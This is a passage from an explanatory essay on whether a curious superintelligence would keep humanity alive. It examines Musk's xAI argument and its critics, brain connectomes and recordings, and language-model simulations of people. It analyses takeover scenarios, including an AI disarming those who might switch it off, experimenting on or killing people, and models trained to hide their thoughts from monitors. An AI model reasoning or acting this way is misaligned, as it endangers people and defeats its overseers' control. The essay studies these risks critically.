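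The agent's interest in actions it doesn't take could also be bad for people. If it wants to know the consequences of everything it could do, that includes how people behave in famine and isolation as well as in peace. It could predict much of this once it understood people well enough, but until then it would often learn more from experimenting on them than from watching them. Orseau also thinks that the agent wouldn't concentrate on one source of information for too long, and might explore elsewhere and return later. This would help people only if they could survive what it did in the meantime.

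### Could it ever run out of things to learn?

A curious AI might stay interested in people forever if there were no limit to what it could learn from them. For an agent that seeks information, that limit depends on how uncertain it was at the start.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on ideal agents, defines information gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. If the agent gives each hypothesis ν a probability w(ν), the entropy is

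Ent(w) = Σ w(ν) × log₂(1 / w(ν))

The agent's entropy is zero if it is certain, one bit if it is undecided between two equally likely hypotheses, and about ten bits if there are a thousand. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the agent can't expect to gain more information in total than the entropy it started with, which was one bit in the coin example.

This limit only helps if the starting entropy is finite, and an agent that considers infinitely many possible worlds may start with infinite entropy. The thesis notes that the agent's total expected gain may then have no finite value, unless the designer makes it value later gains less than earlier ones. This matters here because Orseau and colleagues focus on agents whose beliefs are based on Solomonoff's universal prior. In its standard form, this prior halves a world's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes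 it. The probabilities fall so slowly along the endless list of possible worlds that their entropy is infinite, so the agent's initial uncertainty sets no finite limit on its total expected gain.

However, the agent lives in only one world. Suppose that it initially gives the true laws of this world a probability of one in a million. As it learns, this probability can rise at most to one, which is a gain of about 20 bits. In general, the most that it can gain in favour of the true laws is

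log₂(1 / w)

where w is the probability that it gave them at first. With the universal prior, this is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the world, which is finite for any world that such a program can describe. The infinite total comes from averaging over more and more complicated worlds, and none of them is inexhaustible by itself.

An agent of this kind would therefore eventually lose interest in people, and the birth of new people wouldn't renew that interest. Once it knew the laws of human behaviour and the circumstances in which the next generation would live, it could either predict their behaviour or treat it as noise, and it would learn nothing from them either way.

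But "eventually" could be a very long time, because the limit is on the amount of knowledge, not on how long it takes to acquire. The agent might have to watch societies for thousands of years to learn some of the laws that govern their development. The agents in these theorems also have unlimited computing power, so they immediately understand everything their observations imply. A real AI would need time to work this out, as AlphaZero did with chess, so it could keep making discoveries about people long after it had all the necessary data, though it might need only the data for this, not living people.

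An AI that valued later gains less than earlier ones, as some of these agents must, would be impatient with slow subjects like people, whose lives can't be sped up. If knowledge lost half its value for every century the AI had to wait, a discovery that took a thousand years of observation would be worth only about a thousandth as much as the same discovery today. The AI would prefer to study things it could learn about more quickly.

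A superintelligence might have some curiosity alongside its other goals. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes an agent called BayesExp, which normally pursues rewards but explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent later investigates questions it once ignored. If a paperclip maker worked like this, it would study people while it could learn a lot from them and then go back to making paperclips. Centuries later, its threshold might be low enough for it to take an interest in details it had missed. But it wouldn't have protected people in the meantime for the sake of this later interest, because it would consider only paperclips when it wasn't exploring.

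In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe once. But when it no longer expected to find a noticeably better recipe, it would turn all the other galaxies into cheesecakes made from the best recipe it had found, and never experiment again.

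## Is Musk right that a truth-seeking AI would keep humanity because it is interesting?

Elon Musk has built a company around the idea that a curious AI would spare people. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson of Fox News that he planned an AI called TruthGPT. He said an AI that cared about understanding the universe was "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe", as techyes reports. Three months later he launched xAI to try to understand the universe, according to *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (McBride and Metz, 2023). *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that he said in the same talk that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system are probably less interesting than humanity.

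Musk gave his fullest version of the argument in February 2026 on Cheeky Pint, the interview show hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, where the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him closely. He repeated the short version that July in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), saying that the most important thing for AI safety is for an AI to be as truth-seeking and curious as possible, and that such an AI would "foster humanity".

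In August, Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had bought for $60 billion. According to The Information, as relayed by Landymore (2026) in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, he called it inevitable that people would lose control of AI and said that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Pearl (2026) points out in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* that the account comes from five anonymous insiders.

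### The 2026 version

Musk moved around a good deal in the February interview, but his argument comes to this:

1. xAI will build an AI whose goal is to understand the universe.
2. A mind has to exist to understand anything, so the AI will want intelligence to last, to spread and to take many forms.
3. It will also have to be curious about everything in the universe, including what becomes of humanity.
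4. People are more interesting than what would be there without them. Musk loves Mars but finds it "kind of boring" next to Earth, because it is a bunch of rocks.
5. Killing everyone would gain the AI a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and it would "lose the information associated with humanity".

In the inequality K − S > C, steps 3 and 4 are meant to show that K is large, and step 5 that C is small. Step 5 is right about C. Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy that an AI already running robots on all the rest would add roughly one robot per two billion by taking Earth's share too.

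Musk claims only that an AI whose goal really was seeking truth would want humanity to continue. He said that the AI might not keep to its mission at all, and he called his predictions "only probabilities". He doesn't think humans will control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and he expects robots to do most of the colonising of the galaxy. When The Economist's interviewer reminded him that a year earlier he had put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, he replied that the risk was "not zero" and gave no new figure.

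### Understanding a simpler universe

Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans are three separate goals. Musk replied that understanding needs intelligence, and probably consciousness, so an AI that wanted to understand more would want more of both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that, because Musk expects AIs to be conscious and more intelligent than people, Musk's reply gives an AI a reason to make more AIs but no reason to include humans.

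Step 2 has a worse problem, because an AI that must exist to understand the universe has a reason to disarm anyone who might switch it off. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence again, and Mowshowitz complains that Musk never explains how his plan would overcome it.

That leaves curiosity about where humanity will go. Mowshowitz points out that this question is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". A mind that wanted to understand the universe could make it easier to understand, mostly in ways we wouldn't like. Scott Alexander had made a similar point about xAI in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He imagined an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, weighted by how interesting people find it. While it was weak, it would explore Mayan ruins and send probes to Neptune's moons. Once it was strong enough, it might empty the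 solar system, because it would then know everything about it.

Whether this objection works depends on what "understand" means as a goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has 1,000 bits of uncertainty about humanity's future and could remove 900 of them by watching.

| What the AI does | Bits it learns | Bits it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Watches humanity | 900 | 100 |
| Kills everyone | 0 | 0 |

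An AI that wants to leave as little unknown as possible will kill everyone, while one that wants to learn as much as possible will keep people alive to watch them. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has the second goal. It gains nothing from an answer it has fixed in advance, so Mowshowitz's objection doesn't apply to it. But xAI's mission, to understand the universe, fits either goal. In everyday speech, a student understands a subject when she has few questions left, which is closer to the dangerous goal of leaving little unknown.

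### More interesting than what?

Patel also doubted that humans are the most interesting arrangement of their own atoms. Musk said they are more interesting than rocks, and Patel replied that they are "not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into". Musk then argued that an AI should want scope as well as scale. Many copies of the same robot add very little variety, he said, so it would make no sense to trade humanity for a few more of them.

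Mowshowitz asks why the robots would all have to be the same. If the AI cares about variety, it can make them different. Patel made the same suggestion in the interview, describing a million kinds of robots spread across other star systems, with humans left on Earth. Musk didn't really answer, and the conversation turned to control.

He could have answered it quite well. Suppose the AI has a billion planets and a list of projects ranked by how much each would teach it. It can put the best project on another planet, so if it leaves Earth to people, it gives up only the project ranked one-billionth. Humanity therefore only has to be one of the billion most interesting things in the universe, not the most interesting. Mowshowitz is right that humanity shouldn't be compared with rocks, but it shouldn't be compared with the best conceivable alternative either. The right comparison is with the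 best use of Earth that the AI couldn't carry out equally well elsewhere. Here Musk's appeal to variety adds something to the familiar point that sparing Earth takes few resources.

Musk's argument falls short because extra people, like extra copies of a robot, would teach the AI less and less. An AI that valued scope would have reason to keep a small, diverse group of people and use the rest of the planet for something new.

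It also doesn't protect people from being experimented on. The AI could build strange robots anywhere, but it would need humans to find out what can be done with humans. Mowshowitz asks whether people would enjoy themselves if the AI optimised humanity to be as interesting as possible to it. Alexander suggests that it might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them. After a thousand years of studying happy humans, it might prefer to replace them with intelligent lizard-people. An AI with plenty of room could breed new people for the nastier experiments and leave Earth undisturbed for comparison.

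Alexander also doubts that an AI would share our idea of what is interesting about us. Perhaps the most complex thing about people is how their fingerprints form, and their food culture is a boring consequence of a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. Musk judges Earth more interesting than Mars by human standards, but an AI might use a quite different measure of interest, such as Schmidhuber's compression progress.

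Step 5 also includes two different losses, the information that exists about humanity now and the chance to see "how humanity might evolve into the future". A good enough record might save the information. Only the chance to see that future clearly requires something to go on developing as people would, so scanning people doesn't immediately address this part of Musk's argument.

### Good physics and good values

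Musk insists that the AI be truth-seeking because a deluded mind would only think it understood the universe. Nobody in the debate disputes that. Patel worried that an AI, like Soviet and Nazi scientists, could be truth-seeking about physics without being good in any other way. Musk replied that those physicists had to be truth-seeking to get results, and that someone stuck in a system he can't escape will do his physics within it. He mentioned the German rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said had been on death row for wanting to go to the Moon instead of making weapons. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but released him after about two weeks. Patel pointed out that von Braun then helped the Nazis anyway.

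Musk weakens his own case in his reply, because he explains how a person can have accurate beliefs about rockets and still build them for a terrible regime, which was Patel's point.

Musk's second argument for honesty comes from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The ship's computer, HAL, has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and also to keep them from learning about it, so it decides to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie. Mowshowitz thinks the lesson is that HAL did what its makers asked for and not what they wanted. On that reading, the story is a warning about goals like "understand the universe", which an AI could also satisfy in ways its makers never intended.

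### Could xAI give an AI this goal?

Alexander thought in 2023 that the plan would fail before any of this mattered, because many different goals can earn the same rewards in training, so nobody could make a maximally curious AI. One of his examples was the AI that would empty the solar system. Another was an AI that is curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet. It would pass every test in training, and then it might forbid people to have children, since children would only make its world more complicated. A third AI, in a version of the noisy TV problem, ended up replacing people with random noise.

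Alexander granted that every developer has this problem, but thought Musk's approach made it harder. Companies can practise making models follow orders on the commercial systems they sell now, but maximal curiosity is not much use in an office. Some researchers hope to ask a slightly superhuman AI to help solve alignment, but a curious one might prefer to study insects. Training might also miss good curiosity and produce a similar but very bad goal, such as a curiosity that leads the AI to vivisect people.

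When Patel asked how xAI would stop a model from cheating in training, Musk said that "reality is the best verifier". An engineer can lie about a faulty engine, but it still won't run. Patel answered that an AI could get the physics right and lie to people about everything else. The objection also applies to an AI's goals. An AI trying to understand the universe and one trying to make paperclips would both build working engines, so a reward for working engines would reinforce both equally. Training against physics can make an AI competent, but its developers can't use that training to find out which of the two goals it has.

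Musk's other proposal could help with that. He wants "debuggers" that trace a model's mistake or attempt to deceive back to the stage of training that caused it, down to single neurons if necessary, and he praised Anthropic's work on looking inside models. Such a tool might in principle distinguish the curious AI from the paperclip maker. Mowshowitz suspects that Musk would use it for what he calls "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tools used to read its thoughts, so that it learns to hide them. Musk didn't say he would do this, and finding the source of an error is different from rewarding a model for looking innocent. But he spoke of the debuggers as still to be developed, and in that discussion he cited no experiment in which anyone had given a model a chosen long-term goal and confirmed that it had that goal. Alexander wrote in 2023 that alignment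 researchers were trying to do this and not succeeding.

xAI's record on safety doesn't inspire much confidence either. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes how the company released a major model without a system card, the safety document that developers usually publish. In his post on the interview, Mowshowitz collects reports that xAI's dedicated safety staff had all left. Musk's answer was that everyone's job is safety and that a safety department would be a fake one to reassure outsiders. That might be true of making cars, but checking what an AI wants is a specialised research problem, and somebody has to work on it.

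Musk also told Patel that he would tell Grok, xAI's model, "that's your daddy", and remind it to expand human consciousness. He was joking, at least partly, but if curiosity were enough to protect people, the reminder would be unnecessary. If xAI could reliably make an AI care about humanity, that care would protect people whether or not they were interesting.

Musk has two reasons for not simply training an AI to care about humans. In 2023 remarks that Alexander quotes, he said that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to ask whose morality, and that an AI taught to be good might flip into its opposite. People call this flip the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's evil counterpart in the Super Mario games. Alexander shares the first worry but sees little evidence for the second, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and it had not started praising Hitler. He adds that if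 the effect were real, an AI trained to be curious could flip too, and would then prefer boring things like moon dust to interesting ones like cities.

### Building it first

Musk's August remarks make sense when read with his February argument, though Landymore finds them incoherent because it shouldn't matter who builds an uncontrollable AI first. If nobody can control a superintelligence once it exists, its makers can influence only what it wants at the start, so it matters a great deal who they are. Shin reports that Musk had already told an audience in 2023 that human-level AI was inevitable and that he wanted a say in how it turned out. But this argument supports xAI going first only if the goal it gives its AI is safer than other people's and it can install that goal, and Musk hasn't shown either.

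Alexander would rather build an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be curious, and if it started vivisecting people he could tell it to stop. If he made it curious from the beginning, he could not reverse that choice. Musk would presumably reply that a vastly smarter AI won't take orders for long. In July 2026 he called it "an exercise in vanity" to think he could control one. If he is right, Alexander's AI is safe only while it is weak enough to command, though that would give people some time to find out whether they had made a mistake.

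Nobody has to build either of them. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger, who rejects the idea that our only chance is for an AI to judge us worthy of coming along. People could instead call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. In 2023 Musk said that he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that it didn't seem realistic. By July 2026 he had told The Economist that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone.

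## Could brain scans and recordings hold what a living person would reveal?

If an AI recorded people before killing everyone, it could keep much of the information that Musk said it would lose. A record is stored information or preserved tissue from people. The more a record captures of what living people could teach the AI, the closer S comes to K.

An AI could film people and write down what they say, read their genomes, preserve their brains, or map the connections between their neurons. Each record leaves out something different.

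### A lifetime at ten bits a second

Recordings of speech and behaviour are the easiest to make, because phones and cameras already make billions of them. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, offer a way to estimate how much information a complete recording would contain. They collected measurements, made over most of a century, of how fast people perceive, think and act, and concluded that people handle about 10 bits per second.

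A typist who copies 120 words a minute types about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in information at about the same rate. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits, which a record-holder did in about 5.5 seconds. Reading and recognising objects are somewhat faster, at roughly 30 to 50 bits per second. All of these rates are far below the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses gather.

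Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and lives to 80 has about 1.7 billion waking seconds. At 10 bits per second, that is 17 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. For all eight billion people alive, the total is about 17 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and a colleague have also argued, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), that this unconscious control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. But he found the argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight". So the estimate is probably about right for an AI studying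 what people decide and say, but much too low for one studying how their bodies keep their balance.

The low figure also depends on knowing in advance what matters. Zheng and Meister count which key the typist presses but ignore how hard she presses it, because force doesn't change the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that estimates like theirs come from people performing a fixed task. If an AI kept only the text, it couldn't later use those 2 gigabytes to find out whether people hit the keys harder when they are angry. To guard against such gaps, it could keep everything the senses take in, but at a billion bits per second a lifetime would fill about 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes), a hundred million times as much.

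Transcribing speech involves the same choice on a smaller scale. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) reports estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second in its sounds and about 13 in its words. By these estimates, a transcript loses roughly two-thirds of the information in the sounds.

Even a perfect film of someone's life would leave out whatever they never expressed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make up a memory, while a working copy of the diarist's brain would find the real memory or report that there wasn't one. The report calls the diary model a simulation, because it matches the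 diarist's outputs without the processes that produced them. An emulation reproduces those processes too.

### Genomes and preserved brains

A human genome has three billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits to store, and the whole sequence fits in about 0.8 gigabytes. The genome contains much of what makes a human body and brain develop, but nothing that a person has learned, and it doesn't determine all of the brain's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe genetically identical worms whose nerve connections differ, and genetically identical flies with individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left, that last for days.

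The AI could also keep the brain itself. *The BigBrainWarp toolbox for integration of BigBrain 3D histology with multimodal neuroimaging* describes how researchers on the BigBrain project embedded the complete brain of a 65-year-old man in paraffin, cut it into 7,404 sections 20 micrometres thick, and stained them to show the cell bodies. The digital version shows where the cells are but not how they connect, because synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other, are less than a micrometre across.

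Preserved tissue has a large advantage over a digital file because the AI can decide later what to look for in it. Freezing people's brains, as Turchin suggested, would also take little matter. Eight billion brains at 1.4 kilograms each weigh about 11 million tons, roughly one ten-thousandth of the mass he allowed for housing everyone in space stations.

Preserving brain tissue can damage it. In a well-known sample of human cortex, the blood vessels have collapsed and parts of the support cells around them have swollen, according to *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit*. Scientists also have to slice up a brain to see all its synapses with an electron microscope, so they can't then try another method on the intact brain.

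### Mapping a brain's wiring

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers fix a brain chemically, set it in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from one slice to the next, and people correct the places where it has merged two neurons or cut one short. The first map of a whole adult fruit fly brain, published in 2024, has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Hundreds of researchers and volunteers corrected it, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant.

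Nobody is close to such a map for a mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues give the position in 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers had mapped |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | about 300 | The whole nervous system, in about ten individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Images of whole brains, with people still correcting the tracing |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | One female brain, and one male brain with its nerve cord |
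| Mouse | about 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |

The mouse sample, published by the MICrONS project in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before the researchers sliced the tissue, they recorded the activity of many of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Zanichelli and colleagues stress how rare it is to have both the wiring and the activity of the same brain.

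The human sample is tissue that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient to reach the source of the seizures. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) reports about 57,000 cells in it. Roughly 16,000 of these are neurons, and by 2025 people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them.

Progress could be quick. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, which estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human correction alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The essay's author now thinks five years and about $100 million would be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue with a polymer until light microscopes can see its fine structure, label each neuron with its own combination of colours, and use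 much better tracing software. The author also expects a working emulation of a human brain within a few decades, but this is a guess by someone who has spent a year on the subject and hopes the effort will succeed.

Stanford researchers plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes the plan and reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. The model is meant to imitate the brain rather than copy one, but the scientists still think they need new data.

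### How much room would the records take up?

Images of the cubic millimetre of human cortex, about one-millionth of a brain, fill 1.4 petabytes, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*. Images of a whole brain would therefore fill about 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues use slightly different assumptions and get 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. They add that recent methods can compress such images by up to 128 times, which would reduce the total for one brain to between 11 and 22 exabytes.

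Almost all of this is pictures of tissue, and a list of the connections would be far shorter. Zheng and Meister count about 10¹⁴ synapses and allow 5 bits for the strength of each, which comes to about 60 terabytes (they round it to 50). The list would also have to identify the neuron on the other side of each synapse. With about 10¹¹ neurons, that takes

log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits

so each synapse needs about 42 bits, and the whole list needs about 500 terabytes.

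Zheng and Meister argue that even the smaller of these figures is far more than a brain has stored. Information gets into a brain either through the genome, which contributes at most 0.8 gigabytes, or through the senses. A person who absorbed 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. By their reasoning, everything that made a brain what it is would fit in about 5 gigabytes, and the rest of the wiring would be redundant. This estimate may be too low, since it assumes that unconscious processing adds almost nothing and leaves out the role of chance in wiring a growing brain. The AI would still have to read the brain and understand how it stores things before it could tell which 5 gigabytes to keep.

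Human cells already store information very densely, in DNA, which holds two bits in each pair of letters. A gram of DNA contains about 9 × 10²⁰ pairs, so it could hold about 230 exabytes. At that density, records of everyone alive would need surprisingly little matter:

| Record | One person | Eight billion people | Weight of DNA for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | 0.8 gigabytes | 6 × 10¹⁸ bytes | 0.03 grams |
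| Behaviour, at 10 bits per waking second | 2 gigabytes | 2 × 10¹⁹ bytes | 0.07 grams |
| List of synapses and their strengths | 500 terabytes | 4 × 10²⁴ bytes | 18 kilograms |
| Everything the senses take in | 200 petabytes | 2 × 10²⁷ bytes | 7 tons |
| Uncompressed images of the brain | 1.4 zettabytes | 10³¹ bytes | 50,000 tons |

Storing the raw images of every living brain would take about one two-millionth of the mass that Turchin set aside to house everyone. A real archive would weigh several times more, because it would need spare copies and a way to read them. An AI with the resources to keep people alive could still build that archive many times over.

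Scanning brains is much harder than storing them. *On human nanoscale synaptome* reports that five microscopes took almost six months to photograph a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. At that speed, one microscope would take about 2.5 million years to scan a human brain. If an AI built microscopes a million times faster, it would still need 20 billion of them running for a year to scan everyone. It could avoid most of that work by scanning a sample and storing the other brains until it had a use for them.

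### What a working fly model can predict

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues, in Kristin Scott's laboratory at Berkeley, turned the fly connectome into a model that runs on a computer. They described every neuron with the same simple rule. A neuron builds up electrical charge as signals arrive, loses some of it continually, and fires and resets when the charge reaches a threshold. The effect of one neuron on another depends on how many synapses connect them:

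effect of A on B = ± (number of synapses from A to B) × w

The sign is positive if A excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. Another program had predicted from the images which of these A does. The number w is the same for the whole brain, so the only measured facts in the model are which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, as Troitsky Variant explains.

The researchers then stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. The activity spread through several steps to a neuron called MN9, which extends the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats through. Real flies extend the proboscis when they touch something sweet. The model also predicted which neurons along the way would become active and which of them would trigger the movement without any sugar. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate the neurons in live flies and test these predictions, some of which were wrong.

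This result is impressive for such a crude model, because nobody had trained it to behave like a fly. It is good evidence that wiring alone determines a lot of what happens in short pathways from sensation to movement. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, also report successes with grooming in flies and with the circuit that steadies a zebrafish larva's eyes. A model of that circuit, built from one fish's wiring, correctly predicted how its groups of neurons respond to eye position.

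The fly model can't predict anything that depends on learning, because its connections never change. For example, it can't form a memory like the one a male fly has of being rejected by females. The wiring map also can't show what happens when a chemical such as octopamine spreads through the brain and changes the way many neurons work at once. Because the map comes from a single female, it can't explain why one fly prefers to turn left and another right.

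In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems connected the brain model from Shiu's paper to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. On screen, the fly walks a little clumsily, cleans its head with its front legs, turns towards a smell and eats. Eon had not released its code linking the brain model to the body when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported on it. Without that code, outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring and how much from what engineers added to make the body move, so the video is weak evidence that a wiring map is enough to recreate an animal.

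The worm gives a better idea of how far brain models still have to go. Biologists have had a map of its 300 or so neurons since 1986, and its connectomes are still the most complete of any animal's. Yet the models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe reproduce only some of what a worm does, such as crawling in a realistic zigzag. OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011, can't yet match the way real worms learn or follow a chemical trail.

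### What a map leaves out

Neurons also signal without synapses, which is part of the difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated individual neurons in living worms and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no contact with. These chemicals include small signalling proteins, and the worm's genes code for more than 300 of them.

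Maps also leave out most of what determines how strong a connection is. An electron microscope shows that a synapse exists and how large it is, but little about its receptors or the channels that make a neuron easy or hard to excite. Two brains with the same map could therefore behave differently. Newer methods that swell the tissue can label some of these molecules, but nobody has yet done this for a whole brain while also tracing every connection.

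A single map of a brain can't show how its connections change with experience. But by comparing maps of many people's brains with good records of what had happened to them, an AI might infer much of how people learn, just as someone could work out most of the rules of chess from photographs of thousands of games. The maps and records would have to cover the same people, so the AI would need to begin filming them long before it scanned them.

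A map of the brain also leaves out hormones, hunger, pain and the feel of moving muscles, all of which affect what a brain does next. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain simulations on ten features, including how they represent the body. No simulation scored well on all ten, and some features were absent from every simulation.

For the learning argument, the most important limitation of a brain map is that an AI can't look up the answer to a question nobody had asked when the map was made. With living people, an AI could invent a new game, teach it to them and see who cheats. With only a map, it would have to run the map as an emulation and teach the game to that, because the people had never met the game when they were scanned. If emulation works well, an AI could keep testing a brain in new situations long after its owner has died, but otherwise it could learn only what the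 record already implies.

### Which limits would bind a superintelligence?

Many of today's obstacles are shortages of money, labour and computing power, and a superintelligence would have plenty of all three. Computing power is already the lesser problem. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Other groups have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with much simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think the more basic shortage is of data about how real neurons behave.

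Brain activity is physically hard to record in full. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling each neuron apart. The best efforts reach about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, usually for minutes or hours and too slowly to catch every signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to prevent such recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. Scanning preserved tissue avoids this problem, because the tissue doesn't have to be kept alive and the microscope can work slowly. An AI might therefore have a complete map of someone's brain but only scattered recordings of its activity. This assumes methods that humans know of, though, and a superintelligence might find better ones, such as sensors small enough to sit beside every neuron.

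If preservation destroys a chemical trace in a brain, and nothing else in the tissue or in other records depends on that trace, a superintelligence can't work out what it was. But it could infer many other missing details from ones that survive. Suppose the strength of a synapse depends on its size and on the types of the two neurons it joins. The AI could learn that rule from a small amount of living tissue and then use it to fill in the strengths on every brain map it had. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend much the same strategy to human scientists, who would work out how structure determines function in worms, flies and zebrafish, where they can measure almost everything, and then apply the result to mammals.

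That strategy requires living brains to learn from, and a superintelligence would also need them, at least at first. Nobody knows which details an emulation must include. Hormones, support cells or the shapes of individual molecules may matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues call this a strictly empirical question. The AI could answer parts of it by studying animals or human neurons grown in a dish. But to check that an emulated person reasons and remembers like a real one, it would have to compare the two, and films of dead people would show only the situations someone had filmed.

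Option value therefore gives the AI a reason to keep some people alive until its emulations have passed every test it can think of, and to film those people in as many situations as possible before it scans them. It would have much less reason to keep all eight billion alive, because it could preserve nearly everyone's brain and check its methods on the few people still living.

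## Could simulated people stand in for real ones?

To learn how people behave, an AI could build simulated people, perhaps without copying anyone's brain. A simulated person is a model that imitates how a particular person, or a kind of person, answers and acts. Researchers already make them out of language models, so there is evidence on how well they imitate people. Tom Dekan argues that no model could ever be good enough to stand in for real people.

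### A thousand interviewed Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 adults for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Together, the participants resembled the US population in age, region, education and politics. An AI interviewed each of them for two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer as that person would.

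The people and their simulations both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and completed a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five social science experiments. Two weeks later the people took the tests again, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

The simulations gave the person's own answer to 68.85% of the survey questions, and the people themselves gave the same answer again 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first number by the second gives the paper's best-known figure, a "normalised accuracy" of 85%. This adjusts for people's inconsistency, but it is easy to mistake for the share of answers that the simulations got right.

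| Who answers | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone guessing at random | 27% | 0.33 |
| A simulation that knows the person's age, gender, race and politics | about 58% | 0.71 |
| A simulation that has the interview | 69% | 0.85 |
| The same person, two weeks later | 81% | 1 |

Random guessing scores 0.33, and knowing four facts about a person raises the score to 0.71. The interview closed about half of the remaining gap.

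Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose a woman says yes to a question 80% of the time and no otherwise, depending on her mood. Her answers on two occasions will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18. An AI that knew people very well could predict them better than their own earlier answers do.

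Park and colleagues revised the paper in 2026, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5. Given only the interviews, the model got 69.4% of the survey answers right, hardly more than in 2024, though the two versions may not have scored the same questions. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points, while adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised it by about three. So a different kind of evidence about someone may be more useful to an AI than many more hours of the same kind.

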